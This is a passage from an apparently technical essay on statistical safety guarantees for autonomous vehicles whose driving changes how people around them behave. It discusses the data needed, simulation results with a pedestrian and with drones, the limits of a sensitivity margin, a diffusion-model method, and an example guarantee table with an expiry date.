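Collecting 2.3 trillion encounters is infeasible, but much of that figure comes from a correction term that demands far more data than necessary when failures are rare. If the engineer instead uses the largest recorded error as the radius, the chance that it is too small is at most $(1-\alpha)^n$. Keeping this chance below 1% takes 90 runs for a failure level of 5%, and about 4.6 million for one in a million. The Waymo clips in the cut-in study contain about 11 cut-ins an hour, so a thousand cars driving ten hours a day would meet 4.6 million in six weeks. That is feasible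 for a large company, but it would have to collect the data again for each new policy, and the encounters must be independent and similar enough to count as one kind.

The $\delta$s also add up across updates. If each update has a 1% chance of using misleading recordings, the chance that at least one of 20 does can be as high as 20%.

### Results in simulation

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues first simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves aside as the car approaches. They deliberately left this reaction out of the prediction software. With 1,000 runs per round and a failure level of 10%, the circle's radius settled at about 0.78, in the same units as the minimum distance of 0.8 that the car had to keep from the pedestrian. In every round, the circle contained the pedestrian as often as guaranteed.

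When they recalibrated the same way but without the margin, the circle almost never contained the pedestrian in the early rounds. Coverage recovered only once the policy had stopped changing much. Two methods that kept using the first radius they calculated also failed almost every time. This is good evidence that recalibrating on fresh data without a margin can be dangerous just after a change. But the simulated pedestrian always shied away from the car, and a pedestrian who learns that the car will stop and steps out would be a harder test.

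In the second simulation, a drone flew among five others. Over rounds of 200 runs each, the radius fell from 8 metres to 3.8 after one round and to about 1 metre by the fifth, and the drone made better progress towards its goal. The radius settled even though $\kappa$ was 0.6, well above the proof's limit of one third, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. No drone collided under any of the four methods compared. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other drones had learned to fly among drones that avoid collisions, so their behaviour changed little. The experiment shows that the method can reduce excess caution, but it hardly tests whether the method prevents collisions in a crowd that reacts to the drone.

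They also calculated a radius for each of the five drones and used the largest, reasoning that it covers all five at once. That doesn't follow, because a circle that contains each drone in 90% of runs may contain all five in as few as 50%. Coverage stayed above 90% in these tests, but an engineer should score each run by its worst prediction for any road user.

### Where the margin may be wrong

The margin is only as good as the value used for the sensitivity $\beta$. Engineers can calculate a bound on $\beta$ from a model of how people react, but the bound grows exponentially with the length of the prediction. If a difference can grow by 5% every tenth of a second, it can grow more than elevenfold in five seconds and 130-fold in ten.

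Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating the sensitivity from data instead, by trying a range of radii and taking the steepest change in people's paths. The chance that this estimate is wrong adds to $\delta$. On a public road, trying the radii would also mean using the less cautious policies before they have a guarantee.

A single number $\beta$ may not describe how people react. The theory assumes that a small change in the car's driving causes a proportionally small change in a person's path. But a driver at a side road either waits or goes, and may decide differently if the automated car approaches slightly more slowly. The driver's path then shifts by several metres at once, which would require a very large $\beta$.

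The proof also covers only plans fixed at the start of each run, whereas a car in traffic replans many times during an encounter. The margin depends on how much the policy changes, not on how much time passes. If a company left its driving policy unchanged for a year, the formula would add no margin, even though people had a year to learn what the car does. After a change like Waymo's move to more assertive driving, the method would add a margin once and then treat the first recordings as typical. A further margin for elapsed time would help, but it would require measuring how fast people adapt.

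### Generating data for changed surroundings

Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, handle a different kind of change, assuming that behaviour depends on something the car can observe, such as traffic density. They train a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic samples, to produce typical prediction errors for any value of that quantity. The car observes the current value, generates hundreds of synthetic errors and calculates its radius from them. It then enlarges the radius to allow for differences between the synthetic and real errors.

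The test used a simulated two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles and ten variations in how they moved. The model trained on five of the variations. With the enlarged radius, the predictions met the 90% target in all ten, and there were almost no collisions. When the car could not replan, a version with fixed recordings often failed, and so did one that used synthetic errors without enlarging the radius. Each planning step took less than half a second with 500 to 1,000 generated errors, but the simulated car moved in steps of an eighth of a second, so the software would need to be faster on a road.

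This method needs less data because one model serves many conditions, while Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues need new recordings for every policy. But it does not cover changes caused by the ego vehicle's own driving, which Rahaman and colleagues leave to future work. An engineer might try using the driving policy as the observed quantity. The model could then plausibly interpolate between two policies the company had already deployed, but it would have little basis for predicting how people would respond to a car more assertive than any deployed before. Rahaman and colleagues say that nobody can know the size of a shift without some prior knowledge.

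### A guarantee with an expiry date

These methods all tie a guarantee to particular recordings and a particular way of driving, so a company should state both along with the theorem. This is an example for an invented policy, version 4.2, using the RSS following rule:

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | The ego vehicle does not hit the vehicle ahead in its lane |
| Where it applies | Dry, level motorways at 15 to 30 m/s |
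| Premises about the ego vehicle | Measures gaps and speeds correctly, responds within 0.5 s, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² in that time, then brakes at 6 m/s² or harder |
| Premise about braking | The vehicle ahead brakes at no more than 12 m/s² and does not reverse |
| Premise about merging | A vehicle that enters the lane leaves at least the RSS distance |
| How often the merging premise fails | For at most 21% of merging vehicles (95% confidence), or about 1.9 times an hour |
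| Data | 18,000 merges in 2,000 hours around version 4.2, in one named city, March to May 2026 |
| When the merging premise fails | The ego vehicle brakes at up to 8 m/s² or swerves if it has room; the theorem does not apply until the gap is safe again |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or sooner if the share of short merges exceeds 23%, merges exceed 12 an hour, or the company changes the car's markings, following distance or braking |

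The 21% comes from 3,600 short merges out of 18,000, plus about one percentage point to allow for chance. It is high, but roughly in line with the recordings of German and Chinese traffic, in which one in four lane changes left too little room. The proof stops applying about twice an hour, and the company needs separate evidence about what happens then.

Suppose the company wants version 4.3 to follow other cars more closely. The premise about braking still applies, because it depends on tyres and brakes. The company has to measure the merging premise again, because drivers will have less space to merge into and may use it differently. It could release version 4.3 on 20 cars at first, with a lower top speed. If each car records nine merges an hour and drives ten hours a day, the 20 cars would record another 18,000 merges in ten days. Other drivers would have only those ten days to get used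 to the new version, so its first guarantee should expire after weeks rather than a year.
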